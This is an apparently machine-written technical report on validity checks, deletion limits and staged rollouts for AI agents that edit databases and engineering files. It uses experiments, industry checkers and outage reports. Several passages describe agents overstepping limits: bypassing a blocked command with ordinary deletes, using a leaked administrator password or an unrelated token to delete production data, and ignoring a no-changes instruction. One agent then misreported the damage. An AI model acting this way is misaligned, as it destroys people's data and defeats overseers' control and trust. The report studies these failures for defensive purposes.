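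A redesigned schema can look plausible and still be wrong. *Can LLMs Normalize Databases?* (2026) tested models on splitting large tables into smaller ones to avoid repeated data. With no examples in the prompt, the baseline scored 0.945 out of 1 for having the right columns but 0.482 for whether joining the new tables gives back the original data. A check for missing columns would have passed many of the designs that lost information.

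The check should also start from the old data rather than the agent's design. *AptMQL-Bench* (2026) describes agents that move data into a database of a different type. If an agent leaves a column out of its design, a test based on that design won't detect the omission. The researchers added a fixed script that checks every column of the original database and flags values that have no match in the new one. A person decides which of these are real losses.

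*Schemas That Hold* (2026) tested a similar division of work. Agents proposed schemas for folders of biomedical data, fixed code checked and carried out the proposals, and people decided what reached the database. The checks caught every faulty first proposal in 25 runs, and the agents repaired all but one. The system matched 45.4 million values with their sources, and none of nine planted data errors got through unnoticed. The databases were new and the source files were still available, so a missed error would have been easier to undo than on a live system.

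When comparing every row of a database is impractical, comparing query results can work instead. *DiagDBench* (2026), which tests agents on repairing database problems, runs the same queries before and after the repair. It requires the queries to return some data, since two empty results would match even if the agent had broken something.

Kaya and colleagues ran scripted mistakes on PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB to compare two simpler kinds of gate. One was a list of forbidden patterns in SQL statements, and the other was a restricted account that could read and edit rows but not change the schema. The table shows the share of harmful cases that each gate prevented.

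| Mistake | Cases | Forbidden patterns | Restricted account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping tables or other objects | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the schema | 9 | 67% | 100% |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 50% | 25% |
| Changing many rows | 6 | 100% | 0% |
| Cleaning up the live system instead of the test system | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The pattern list missed a change to a narrower column type because the statement didn't look destructive. The restricted account blocked that change only because it blocks every schema change, so it is no use for an agent whose job is to write migrations. Neither gate could detect a valid clean-up command aimed at the wrong system. The pattern list probably did better here than it would in practice, because the same people wrote the list and the mistakes it was tested on in the same week.

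Kaya and colleagues also gave small open models live tasks and measured the damage by comparing the database before and after. They marked every fiftieth row and counted a loss if a marked row disappeared or changed improperly. In a task where five orders with negative totals made a report fail, this method missed deletions in 19 of 612 trials, in which agents deleted orders without touching a marked row. Such a sample would miss a random deletion of five rows about 90% of the time.

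When the restricted account wasn't allowed to run the command that empties a table, agents deleted rows from the same table with an ordinary delete command in 6 of 36 paired trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. The researchers had left an administrator's password in one of the tables. It appeared in an agent's results in 106 trials, and the agent used it in 24 of them. Eighteen of those 24 were in a task that asked for a new required field, which the agent's own account wasn't allowed to add. Restrictions on one account therefore protect the database only if the agent can't get the password to another.

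## What long use in industry shows about rule checkers

The experiments on AI agents are recent, and most used tasks that researchers wrote for the purpose. Chip designers, programmers and railway engineers have used rule checkers on real work for decades. Their experience shows how people deal with false alarms and exceptions, and how a dangerous error can get past several checks in a row.

### Geometric rules for chips

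A chip's layout is a set of flat shapes on a stack of layers. The factory, or *foundry*, turns each layer into a mask and prints the pattern onto silicon. Printing blurs edges, so a wire drawn too thin may break and two wires drawn too close may merge. Successive layers also never line up perfectly. Geometric design rules set minimum widths, gaps and overlaps to allow for both problems.

In their 1980 textbook *Introduction to VLSI Systems*, Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of Xerox put such rules into a simple form that designers could follow without knowing the chemistry behind them. They expressed every distance as a multiple of one length, λ, which depends on how precisely a factory can print and align a chip's layers. Metal wires had to be at least 3λ wide and 3λ apart. A transistor forms where a strip of polysilicon crosses a conducting region, and the strip had to extend 2λ past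 the region's edge. If it stopped at the edge, a slight misalignment would let current leak around the end, and the transistor would not switch off properly.

Modern foundries give distances in nanometres and may have thousands of rules for one process, but a program still checks the rules by measuring shapes. The foundry normally runs this design rule check itself when a layout arrives and rejects any layout that fails. A set of masks for an advanced chip costs millions of dollars, and the foundry can promise working chips only for shapes it knows it can print. A bad shape can also damage other chips on the same wafer, for example if a sliver of the light-sensitive coating is so narrow that it peels off and lands on one of them.

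A foundry's check of a chip layout is an unusually strong safeguard because the foundry didn't draw the layout, and the designer can't get the chip made without passing the check. An agent can't bypass it the way it can bypass a checker inside a schematic library.

### Comparing the layout with the schematic

A layout can obey every geometric rule and still be the wrong circuit. For example, a wide strip of metal that joins the power supply to ground is easy to print. Chip designers therefore run a second program, the *layout-versus-schematic* comparison. It identifies transistors where polysilicon crosses a conducting region, traces which shapes touch each other, and builds a netlist. It then compares this netlist with the one from the schematic and reports any part or connection that appears in only one of them.

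The schematic serves as a specification here, and it takes no extra work because designers need it anyway. In the tests on building models, however, every edit needed its own specification.

The comparison can't detect a mistake in the schematic itself, because a layout that faithfully copies the wrong logic still matches. An agent that can edit both files could also clear an error by changing the schematic to fit the layout, so the agent that edits the layout shouldn't be able to edit the schematic.

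### Waivers

Sometimes a layout breaks a rule for a good reason. A memory chip repeats the same cell millions of times, so designers want that cell as small as possible. If the foundry has built and measured a cell whose wires are closer together than the general rule allows, it can grant a *waiver*, a recorded decision to allow a specific rule violation. A good waiver includes the rule, the exact shapes, the reason and the name of the person who approved it.

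Waivers cause trouble when they cover more than the case someone examined. Suppose a rule requires a gap of 100 nm, and the foundry accepts a gap of 90 nm in one cell. If the waiver lists only the rule and the cell, a later edit that narrows the gap to 70 nm will pass too. If it records the exact shapes, the checker will report the error again when any of them change. A team can also copy an old chip's waivers to a new design, or approve a long list just before a deadline without looking at each one. Companies rarely publish their waiver lists, so it's hard to tell how common these abuses are.

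For layouts that agents edit, the waiver should record the exact shapes it covers, because an agent can make hundreds of small changes to a cell long after the engineer who approved the waiver last looked at it.

### Chips that need another version

A chip company tests the first chips from the foundry to see whether they are good enough to go into production. If they aren't, it has to correct the design and pay for another manufacturing run, called a *respin*. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey conducted with Wilson Research Group, 5% of the respondents working on chips reported success with the first version, down from 14.4% in 2024. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* gives 24% for 2022. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Harry Foster of Siemens puts the historical figure at around 30%.

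The decline may be less steep than it looks. The survey's *Executive Findings* (Siemens EDA, 2026) explain that the method of recruiting participants changed in 2024, so earlier figures are less comparable with later ones. The 2026 survey had 320 participants working on chips, and 5% of 320 is only 16 people. Projects on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the most complicated chips, were also strongly represented.

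Nearly all of these chips must have passed the geometric rules or had waivers, because foundries would otherwise have refused them. According to Siemens, logic errors remain a major cause of respins, and respondents also named firmware, security, power and timing. The five leading causes in 2022 were, in order, logic, analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield (the share of chips that come out working). A layout that is hard to manufacture would mostly show up as poor yield, the last of the five. Neither the geometric rules nor the comparison with the schematic tests for logic errors, which are faults in what the chip does.

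The geometric rules may have stopped thousands of errors on each chip before manufacturing. Those errors never cause a respin, so the survey doesn't show that the rules are ineffective. But after more than four decades of work on such rules, companies still spend about half of a project's time verifying what the chip does, according to Siemens EDA.

### Why programmers ignore checkers

Chip designers have to satisfy the foundry, but programmers can often ignore a checker, and false alarms give them a reason to. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) describe what they learned from selling Coverity, a bug finder with about 700 customers by the end of 2009. In their experience, trouble starts easily when more than 30% of a tool's reports are false alarms. People stop trusting the tool and dismiss complicated reports as false, which lowers their trust further.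 The company aimed for a false alarm rate below 20% on its established checks and usually accepted missing some bugs to achieve it.

Many of the alarms that people called false were correct. One programmer wrongly insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one position past the end of an array. Bessey and colleagues found that people usually label a report false if they don't understand it. For many years the company therefore left out checks for errors between parts of a program that run at the same time, because these errors were hard to explain to users, though not especially hard to find.

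Users can also resist improvements to a checker. At one company, version 2.4 of the tool found about 2,400 errors, and the programmers fixed about half of them. Version 3.6 then reported 3,600, and the manager was furious. Some customers, most often those that used the tool as a gate, refused to upgrade before a release. A gate can therefore be running old rules just before a release, when checking matters most.

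Customers with thousands of old errors often recorded them and fixed only new ones. The validity check for building models similarly counts only new errors.

Missed errors attract far less attention than false alarms. A fault in the early research version of Coverity's tool made it skip most uses of arrays for more than nine months. A checker that skips part of a file lists fewer errors, which can make the file seem better than it is.

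### When Google lets a rule block a change

Google tried three times to get its programmers to use FindBugs, a bug finder for Java. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) reports that the first attempt, a web page listing the bugs, got little use. In the second, in 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%, because many of the real bugs weren't important enough to fix. The third attempt showed warnings during code review. Google stopped doing this in 2011, partly because false alarms had made programmers lose trust in the tool.

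The timing of error reports also affects whether programmers fix the errors. TechBeacon describes a similar experience with Facebook's bug finder, Infer. Programmers fixed almost none of the errors when the Infer team first reported them, but over 70% when the same analysis ran on each change during code review.

Sadowski and colleagues count a report as an *effective false positive* if the programmer takes no action after seeing it, even if the bug is real. Google's later system used this measure to decide where a check belongs:

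| | Blocks the build | Appears as a comment in code review |
|---|---|---|
| Effective false positives | None | Less than 10% |
| Repair | Easy, and automatic where possible | May need more thought |
| Subject | Correctness only | Also style and simplification |
| Violations in existing code | The team fixes them all first | May remain |

Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each comment from a check. In early 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, and programmers or reviewers clicked "Not useful" 250 times a day. If a check draws too many complaints, the team switches it off until its author improves it. One check on text formatting drew about one complaint a week, although it was right every time. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the error message to state which placeholder the function accepts.

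Some teams also asked for checks that block changes from entering the shared code. Most of these teams had very specific rules for their own library or small design language, and the rules had no false positives. Rules for engineering files could also avoid false positives if they are similarly narrow, such as "this supply line may not exceed 3.6 V".

A blocking rule can also catch an edit that is valid but wrong. Java programs often compress a 64-bit number `f` into 32 bits with the expression `(int) (f ^ (f >>> 32))`, which combines its upper and lower halves. If someone later changes `f` to a 32-bit number, the program still compiles. But shifting a 32-bit number by 32 places has no effect in Java, so the expression combines `f` with itself and always gives zero. Google's engineers found and fixed 31 such cases while making the pattern a blocking error.

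### What an agent's patience changes

An agent doesn't get bored with warnings or resent a tool that finds new ones. In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann argues that this makes language models well suited to writing formal proofs. It doesn't matter if the model produces nonsense, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again.

False rejections are tolerable for proofs because they only waste time. If an agent rewrites a sound proof to satisfy the checker, the new proof still establishes the same theorem. With schematics, people who see too many false alarms start to ignore true ones, but an agent may act on the false ones and damage a good design.

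Google's measure counts an alarm as useful if the programmer acts on it, so an agent that acts on every alarm would make every rule look perfect. A team would instead have to give an engineer a sample of the refused edits and ask which were actually wrong.

A rule can also become less suitable for blocking as agents improve. Suppose a rule catches every edit that breaks it but also refuses 1% of sound edits. If 100 of 1,000 edits break the rule, the checker refuses all 100 and also 9 sound edits, so about 8% of its refusals are false. If a better agent breaks the rule only 10 times in 1,000 edits, the checker refuses those 10 and about 10 sound edits, so about half of its refusals are false.

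The engineers who approve waivers have no more patience for reviewing them than they did before AI agents. An agent that can request a waiver when it disagrees with a rule can easily produce more requests than an engineer will read carefully.

### Counting the rules that don't exist

Trains in much of Europe use the European Train Control System (ETCS), which tells the driver how far and how fast the train may go. The system depends on track data, such as speed limits and the positions of *balises* (transponders between the rails). In *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, Lecomte and Germain (2026) describe a checker for this data at CLEARSY, a French company that specializes in safety-critical systems. They extracted 147 rules from four of the European specifications and sorted them by what a checker would need to test them.

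| Kind of rule | Rules | Testable from the track data? |
|---|---|---|
| Track geometry | 43 | Yes |
| Content of messages to the train | 45 | No, someone must decode the messages |
| Behaviour of equipment on the train | 30 | No, this needs a simulation |
| Operating procedures | 19 | No, they aren't in the data |
| Encoding of messages | 10 | No, this needs tests at the level of single bits |

Only 43 of the 147 official requirements (29.3%) can be tested from the track data, and CLEARSY had written rules for 22 of them. The checker's *rule coverage*, the share of the official requirements that it tests, was therefore 15%. The checker has 82 rules in total, but the other 60 are internal guidelines and consistency checks. A team told only that the checker ran 82 rules and found no errors would not know that 125 of the official requirements were untested.

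Other methods cover some of the gaps. For example, the equipment that encodes the messages enforces the encoding rules. But few teams that design brackets or cloud systems have a list like this, so most can't calculate their coverage.

Lecomte and Germain tried 42 of the rules on a track file with deliberate errors. Twenty-eight returned "OK", seven found violations, and seven returned "NONE" because the file contained nothing for them to test. One of the rules that returned "NONE" limits the length of loops, and the track had no loops. In ordinary logic, "every loop is short enough" is true of a track without loops, so a checker without a "NONE" result would have reported 35 passes instead of 28.

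The distinction matters when an agent edits the file. Some of Wynter's agents deleted the features that a checker had flagged, and an agent could likewise clear a violation about an overlong loop by deleting the loop. The result would then change to "NONE", and a gate could hold such edits for an engineer to review.

All seven violations matched errors the team had planted. The authors don't state how many planted errors the rules missed, so the test doesn't give a catch rate.

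### Rules written by a language model

Claude wrote the 82 rules, and people reviewed them. One rule requires balises in the same group to be at least 5 m apart. The checker multiplies distances by 100 before comparing them, so the rule has to use 500. Some early drafts of the distance rules used unscaled values. A rule with 5 instead of 500 would be valid and run, but it would accept balises 5 cm apart.

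Even the correct version compares only balises on the same section of track, so it can't detect two that are too close together on either side of a boundary between sections. CLEARSY still has to write the rule for that case.

Reviewers at CLEARSY compare each rule with the clause it comes from and reject it if it is too strict, too loose or in the wrong units. The company already required an engineer other than the author to review every rule, and it now requires the same for rules the model writes. The reviewers and the software caught several kinds of plausible mistake, including rules that confused a position within one section of track with a position along the whole line. Lecomte and Germain haven't yet published how many rules the reviewers rejected, so it's unclear how reliably the model writes them.

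Claude also wrote scenarios for CLEARSY's train simulator. In one case, the file was well formed and the software could read it, but the simulator refused to load it because two fingerprints were missing. These are short codes calculated from data to show that nobody has altered it. Lecomte and Germain present the refusal as evidence that checks can contain a model's mistakes, but the simulator didn't find a fault in the track or the speeds. A scenario with a wrong speed limit and correct fingerprints would have passed that test.

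A scenario can also obey every track rule and be useless for its purpose. Lecomte and Germain give the example of an exercise that teaches drivers to deal with a lost radio connection. The exercise can't take place on a line with ETCS Level 1, which has no radio session. They suggest that a model could compare the purpose with the track before anyone builds the scenario.

### The wrong speed at La Milesse

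On 22 December 2019, a high-speed train from Paris to Rennes changed tracks near La Milesse at 165 km/h. The points there were safe only up to 100 km/h, but the cab display showed a limit of 170. Nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. The error was discovered because a conductor noticed a jolt that threw a barman off balance, and the driver reported it the next day.

France's land transport accident investigators traced the cause to a typing error. According to BEA-TT's *Rapport d'enquête technique sur la survitesse d'un TGV à La Milesse* (2021), one person had spent a month copying data from paper plans into a file, eight hours a day, and had entered 170 instead of 100. The error then got past several checks:

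1. Two people, one after the other, compared the file with the plans and missed it.
2. A subcontractor checked the next file in the process twice, but used the first file as the reference for speeds.
3. Automated tests checked the speeds in the program generated from these files, and this check also relied on the wrong data.
4. The manufacturer should then have validated every speed limit against the requirements, but it left out the limit for these points. The outside assessor didn't notice the omission.

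The railway standards call for three independent people, one to do the work, one to verify it and one to validate the result. At La Milesse, the later checkers compared one copy of the error with another. The same thing happens when a chip's layout matches a faulty schematic, or when a language model checks its circuit against its own summary of a datasheet.

A simple range check wouldn't have helped, because 170 km/h was the correct limit for another set of points nearby. Maintenance staff inspected those points first, since they were the only ones in the area with that limit.

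BEA-TT recommended formal methods for validating such files, and Lecomte and Germain cite the event as a reason for their work. Whether a formal rule would have caught the error depends on what it compares. One of their rules requires every speed to be positive, and 170 would pass. A useful rule would calculate the highest safe speed for the type of points and compare the entered speed with it. It would need a record of the type entered separately from the speed, so that one slip couldn't make both wrong.

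The manufacturer had also corrected similar errors earlier, but had no formal process for learning from them. Someone could learn from an agent's corrected mistakes by reviewing them for errors that other files might share.

### What cheaper proofs could add

A *formal proof* about a program covers every possible input, not just the ones someone tests. Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

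The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tries to crash programs by running them on huge numbers of generated inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the places where these tests feed data into a library. They show that, in a mathematical model of a particular processor and operating system, the program exits normally for the specified inputs under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

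*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes a project in which a program much smaller than the proofs can check each step, so people only have to read the statement that the proofs establish and decide whether it is the one they need. The existing tests supplied most of that statement, since "doesn't crash" is a sensible requirement for almost any library.

Category Labs, which is verifying its own blockchain software, notes that a proof about a design can miss a fault in the program if the program differs from the design. In another case, a proof about the program itself exposed a fault that an ordinary review by Claude had missed.

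If proofs were easier to produce, they would help most with the programs that edit engineering files. An agent could submit a script with a proof that, for example, every door stays attached to its wall in any valid building model. The gate would then only have to check the proof. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for approving every script that an agent might write, but it doesn't prevent an agent from proving that a particular script is safe. Developers could also prove that a checker applies its rules correctly, which would have exposed the fault that made Coverity's early tool skip arrays.

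Neither kind of proof supplies a missing requirement or corrects a false record. At La Milesse, the driver would still have seen 170 km/h even if the signalling software had been proven to always display the speed limit in its data file, because the file contained that incorrect limit.

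## Incidents in which a harmful change passed its checks

After a serious outage, large cloud companies often publish a report like the one on La Milesse, explaining what changed and why nothing stopped it. Developers whose AI agents have deleted a database sometimes do the same. Unlike benchmarks, these accounts describe real damage, and many identify the check that the harmful change passed.

### When the rules don't match the program

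CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of the Windows operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends customers new detection rules, which the software reads as data, not program code. Each rule gives a pattern for every field in a fixed list. Before release, a program called the Content Validator compares each rule with the definition of that list.

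According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition for one kind of rule listed 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because every rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the software never read that field. On 19 July 2024, the company released a rule with a specific pattern there. The validator accepted the rule because the definition allowed such a pattern. The software then read past the end of its list of 20 values, and Windows crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows installations were online again.

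Earlier tests had missed the mismatch for the same reason. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in field 21. CrowdStrike also stress-tested each new kind of rule when it was introduced, but not the individual rules added later.

Checking that the two numbers, 21 and 20, matched would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike has added this check to the process that builds the software. Loading the new rule on a test computer would also have exposed the fault, even if nobody had thought to compare the numbers. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule before release.

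Google had a similar failure on 12 June 2025. Every request to Google Cloud goes through a program that checks permissions and usage limits, and Google had added a new check to this program two weeks earlier. Google released the new code one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the rollout. Then a policy with unintended blank fields entered the database, which copied it to every region within seconds, and the program crashed everywhere. Google's full report is on the status page of a customer, Ventrata, under the title *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

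Google's report doesn't mention a check on the policy. If no legitimate policy leaves those fields blank, a schema check could have required them and would have rejected this one. Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because the restarting programs overloaded the database they all read from.

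A check did detect the fault in the Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, uses a machine learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a bot. Every few minutes, a program generates a file listing the model's inputs and sends it to all of Cloudflare's servers. That day, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query behind this file began to return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 inputs, but the new one exceeded the server software's limit of 200 (Cloudflare, 2025). The software detected this but had no code to handle the error, so it crashed. Most traffic was back about three hours after the first errors.

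The check ran too late, after the file had reached every server. If Cloudflare had applied the same limit before sending the file out, the servers would have kept using the old file. The company has since said it will check files from its own programs as strictly as files from users. Files from a team's own agent should be checked just as strictly.

Servers with an older version of the software didn't crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that block bots would have turned away many real people. An automatic check that only looked for crashes would have missed this.

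### Safety checks that gave the wrong answer

On 23 July 2026, Microsoft started repairing an optical device in its West US cloud region's network. A faulty program expanded the request to all the optical devices that connected one datacenter to the outside. A safety check was supposed to confirm that at least one of two redundant paths would stay available, but it tested each device individually, according to Microsoft's explanation quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026). Losing any one device was presumably harmless while the others kept working, so the check passed and the system isolated all of them. Traffic into and out of the region was disrupted for 4 hours and 57 minutes. Barua (2026), in *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage*, counts 19 other companies' services that reported problems as a result.

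A validity checker for an agent's edits could have the same flaw. If it tests each deletion in a batch separately against the original configuration, it could let the agent remove both servers of a redundant pair.

A check can also be wrong because it runs too early. Microsoft updates its network gateways in stages, so one of two redundant gateways keeps working while the other restarts. On 30 September 2026, the system marked restarted gateways as healthy before they had reloaded their routing information, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). The update then moved on to the second gateway, and some customers lost their connection because neither gateway had its routes.

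An outage of Azure Front Door, Microsoft's service for delivering websites worldwide, had a similar cause. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes how customers' configuration changes go to a few servers first and spread only while error rates stay low. On 29 October 2025, a faulty configuration passed this check at every stage because the crash it caused came in a clean-up step that ran after the servers had reported success. By the time of the crash, the configuration was in use worldwide, and the system had saved it as the "last known good" version for use in emergencies.

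### Valid commands with the wrong target

Customers can bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare. In February 2026, the company introduced a program to remove blocks that customers no longer wanted there. The program was meant to request the list of blocks awaiting deletion, but it sent the parameter `pending_delete` without a value. The server treated this as a request for all blocks, and the program began to delete them all.

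A new Cloudflare program, part of a project to replace risky manual changes with safer automatic ones, took about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks offline in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. Each deletion it made was valid. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that code review and tests had concentrated on customers removing blocks, not on a program doing so by itself.

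AI agents have made the same kind of mistake. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), is a first-hand account of one case. In early 2026, Grigorev, who runs the course website DataTalks.Club, was using the coding agent Claude Code to move a second website to Amazon's cloud. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent had advised against putting both sites on the same infrastructure, but Grigorev wanted to avoid the cost and trouble of two setups. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish real resources from duplicates that were safe to delete. The agent ran `terraform destroy`, a valid command, and deleted the live site's network, services, database and database snapshots. Grigorev eventually recovered the data.

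A person who read the list of planned deletions could have noticed the production database on it. But the discussion page *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026) quotes Grigorev as saying that the agent ran both `terraform plan` and `terraform apply`, "instead of going through the plan manually".

Prisma, which makes the database tool involved, describes how a request for a single schema field ended with 87 tables dropped because a settings file pointed at the production database. The tool did not check which database it was changing, and its warning about data loss named the option that overrides it. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and that backups saved only part of the data. That case also involved Prisma and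 may be the same one.

### Changes that went around the gate

Front Door had an earlier outage on 9 October 2025. The gate worked that time and blocked a faulty configuration, but engineers then bypassed it when they cleaned up the stuck data by hand, which let the configuration spread. The outage disrupted about 6% of the service in Europe and 16% in Africa. Microsoft now requires clean-up operations to pass the same checks as any other change.

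In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs programs, deleted the live database of an application that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes, but that instruction was only text in a conversation, and nothing on the write path enforced it. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, admitted the failure and announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The agent also gave a wrong account of the damage, and Lemkin later said it would have been better to challenge that account.

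PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its database in April 2026. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, writes that the agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in the code editor Cursor. The news aggregator bubbles.town summarizes what happened:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment and found that its credentials didn't match.
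2. It decided to solve this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database.
3. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token for managing web addresses, but it also allowed the holder to delete production volumes.
4. It sent one valid request, and Railway deleted the volume along with the backups stored in it.

The deletion took nine seconds. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports Crane's complaint that Railway had neither asked for confirmation nor limited the token to one environment. Railway later recovered the data.

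Masad, Grigorev and Crane don't dispute that an agent issued the command, but they place the blame differently. Crane criticizes Cursor and Railway for selling unsafe products, while Grigorev takes the blame himself in his title, "How I Dropped Our Production Database".

### What could have limited the damage

Some of these incidents had more than one cause, so the table gives the main one. The last column is a judgement based on the published accounts.

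| Incident | Main cause | What would probably have limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Rules didn't match the program | Staged rollout |
| Google, June 2025 | Program couldn't handle the data | Staged rollout of the policy |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Rules didn't match the program | Keeping the old file after an error |
| Front Door, 29 October 2025 | Checker was wrong | Longer waits between stages |
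| West US, July 2026 | Checker was wrong | Limit on devices per request |
| Gateways, September 2026 | Checker was wrong | Longer waits between gateways |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Wrong target | Limit on deletions |
| DataTalks.Club, 2026 | Wrong target | Human approval |
| Prisma's example | Wrong target | Human approval |
| Front Door, 9 October 2025 | Change outside the checked path | No manual override |
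| Replit, July 2025 | Change outside the checked path | No access to the live database |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Change outside the checked path | Narrower token, separate backups |

Ordinary checks are still useful. On 24 April 2026, a faulty template produced a configuration file with invalid syntax and took down the search company Lucidworks' whole platform for about eight minutes (Lucidworks, *SaaS Platform Service Routing Disruption*, 2026). A parser that checked the file when it was written would have caught the error. Conference slides from USENIX (2026) describe a dataset with wrong city names that passed evaluation because the tool couldn't detect them. Users found the error after publication. The team could add a rule for this, but only after someone had thought of the problem.

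Most of the measures in the last column limit how much a bad edit can destroy, or how long the damage lasts, without requiring anyone to define a correct edit.

### Limits on deletion

A deletion limit is a simple transition check that counts the items an edit removes and, if there are too many, refuses the edit or holds it for a person to review. After the February outage, Cloudflare announced a *circuit breaker*, which stops changes that remove addresses too fast or too broadly. The faulty program removed an average of 22 blocks a minute. A limit of 100 an hour, for example, would have stopped it in under five minutes, and about 1,000 fewer blocks would have gone offline.

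A limit on how many items an agent can delete has to be higher than normal use, or it will hold up routine work. It also has to apply to the total across edits, because an agent can delete a thousand rows one at a time. The most serious weakness is that the number of items may be a poor measure of their importance. At PocketOS, the agent deleted only one volume. A useful limit for storage would count the data inside the volume or require approval to delete any production volume.

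*Deletion protection* is a setting on an individual resource that blocks its deletion until someone turns the setting off. Many cloud databases offer it at no extra charge, so the main drawback is an extra step when a team wants to delete something. But an agent with administrator rights can turn it off. Terraform has a similar setting, `prevent_destroy`, which stops working if the agent removes the whole resource, including the setting, from the file. Neither setting stops an ordinary delete command from removing rows inside a database.

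A provider can also delay deletion. Railway already had a policy of keeping some deleted data for 48 hours, and it extended the policy after the PocketOS incident, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). A delay helps only if someone notices the loss in time. The provider also has to store the data for two more days, and a company that has to erase personal data immediately would need an exception.

### Staged rollout

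In a *staged rollout*, a change goes to a small share of machines first. If they stay healthy for a set time, the change spreads to more machines; otherwise, the system restores the old version. If the first stage covers 1% of machines and a fault shows up there, the other 99% never receive the change, even if nobody predicted that kind of fault.

Cloudflare now uses this method for most of its internal configuration changes. It announced the plan in December 2025, after a second outage, on 5 December, affected 28% of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). That outage involved a setting in a different system, which also sent changes to the whole network at once. In its account of the finished work, Cloudflare says that a file like the one from November would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. Servers that can't read a new file keep using the old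 one.

The main drawback is delay. Front Door's changes used to reach all servers in 5 to 10 minutes, and after the October outages Microsoft raised this to about 45. The difference matters to a customer trying to block an attack. Cloudflare had similarly sent out its bot file quickly because attackers often change their methods. Microsoft has tried to recover some speed with a program it calls Food Taster, which runs separately on every server, loads each new configuration first, and passes it on only if nothing goes wrong. Food Taster handles no customer traffic, so customers wouldn't notice if it crashed.

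A staged rollout also fails if the fault doesn't show up during the wait. Google's new code went through every region without a problem because no policy triggered the faulty part. On Front Door, the crash came after the health check. Longer waits would help with delayed crashes, but not with a fault that nothing triggers during the rollout. Health checks also don't detect a wrong city name or a price in the wrong currency, because the machines keep running normally.

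Some artifacts exist only once. A company can't apply a migration to 1% of a single production database and watch what happens, although it can run the migration on a copy. For a circuit board, the equivalent of the first stage of a rollout is a small batch of prototypes, which costs money and takes weeks.

### Rollback and backups

If a bad change gets through, the operator needs a good version to return to and a way to install it, and both can fail. In the Front Door incident, the bad configuration had replaced the saved good one. Restoring the servers was also slow because each had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about 4.5 hours. In the West US outage, the automatic rollback needed the network connection that the change had cut.

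The gateways in September 2026 did better because they could recover without the network or an engineer. After about 30 minutes without a reply from the central system, they loaded a locally stored configuration and reconnected.

Reversing a harmful change may not undo all of its effects. After Cloudflare's February outage, many customers could put their addresses back online with a switch on a web page. But for about 300 blocks of addresses, the deletion had also removed the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services, and engineers had to restore those settings by hand. The faulty program ran for 50 minutes, but the incident lasted more than six hours.

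Backups should be in an account that the agent can't reach. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the backups disappeared with the database. Crane initially reported losing three months of reservations. Teams should also regularly restore a backup to an empty database and compare the number of rows with the original, since a backup job can run without errors for months and still leave out a table.

Backups require storage and some engineering time. According to Grigorev's title, Amazon costs rose by 10% after the incident. A team that backs up every night can still lose up to a day of orders, and a backup can't recall a sent email or a board that has gone to the factory.

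### Human approval of the planned difference

An engineer can read the list of changes before the system carries them out. To make this review reliable, the gate should apply exactly the plan that the engineer saw. Terraform can save a plan to a file and apply it later, and the apply fails if the recorded state has changed in the meantime. The agent may prepare the plan but shouldn't have the credentials to apply it.

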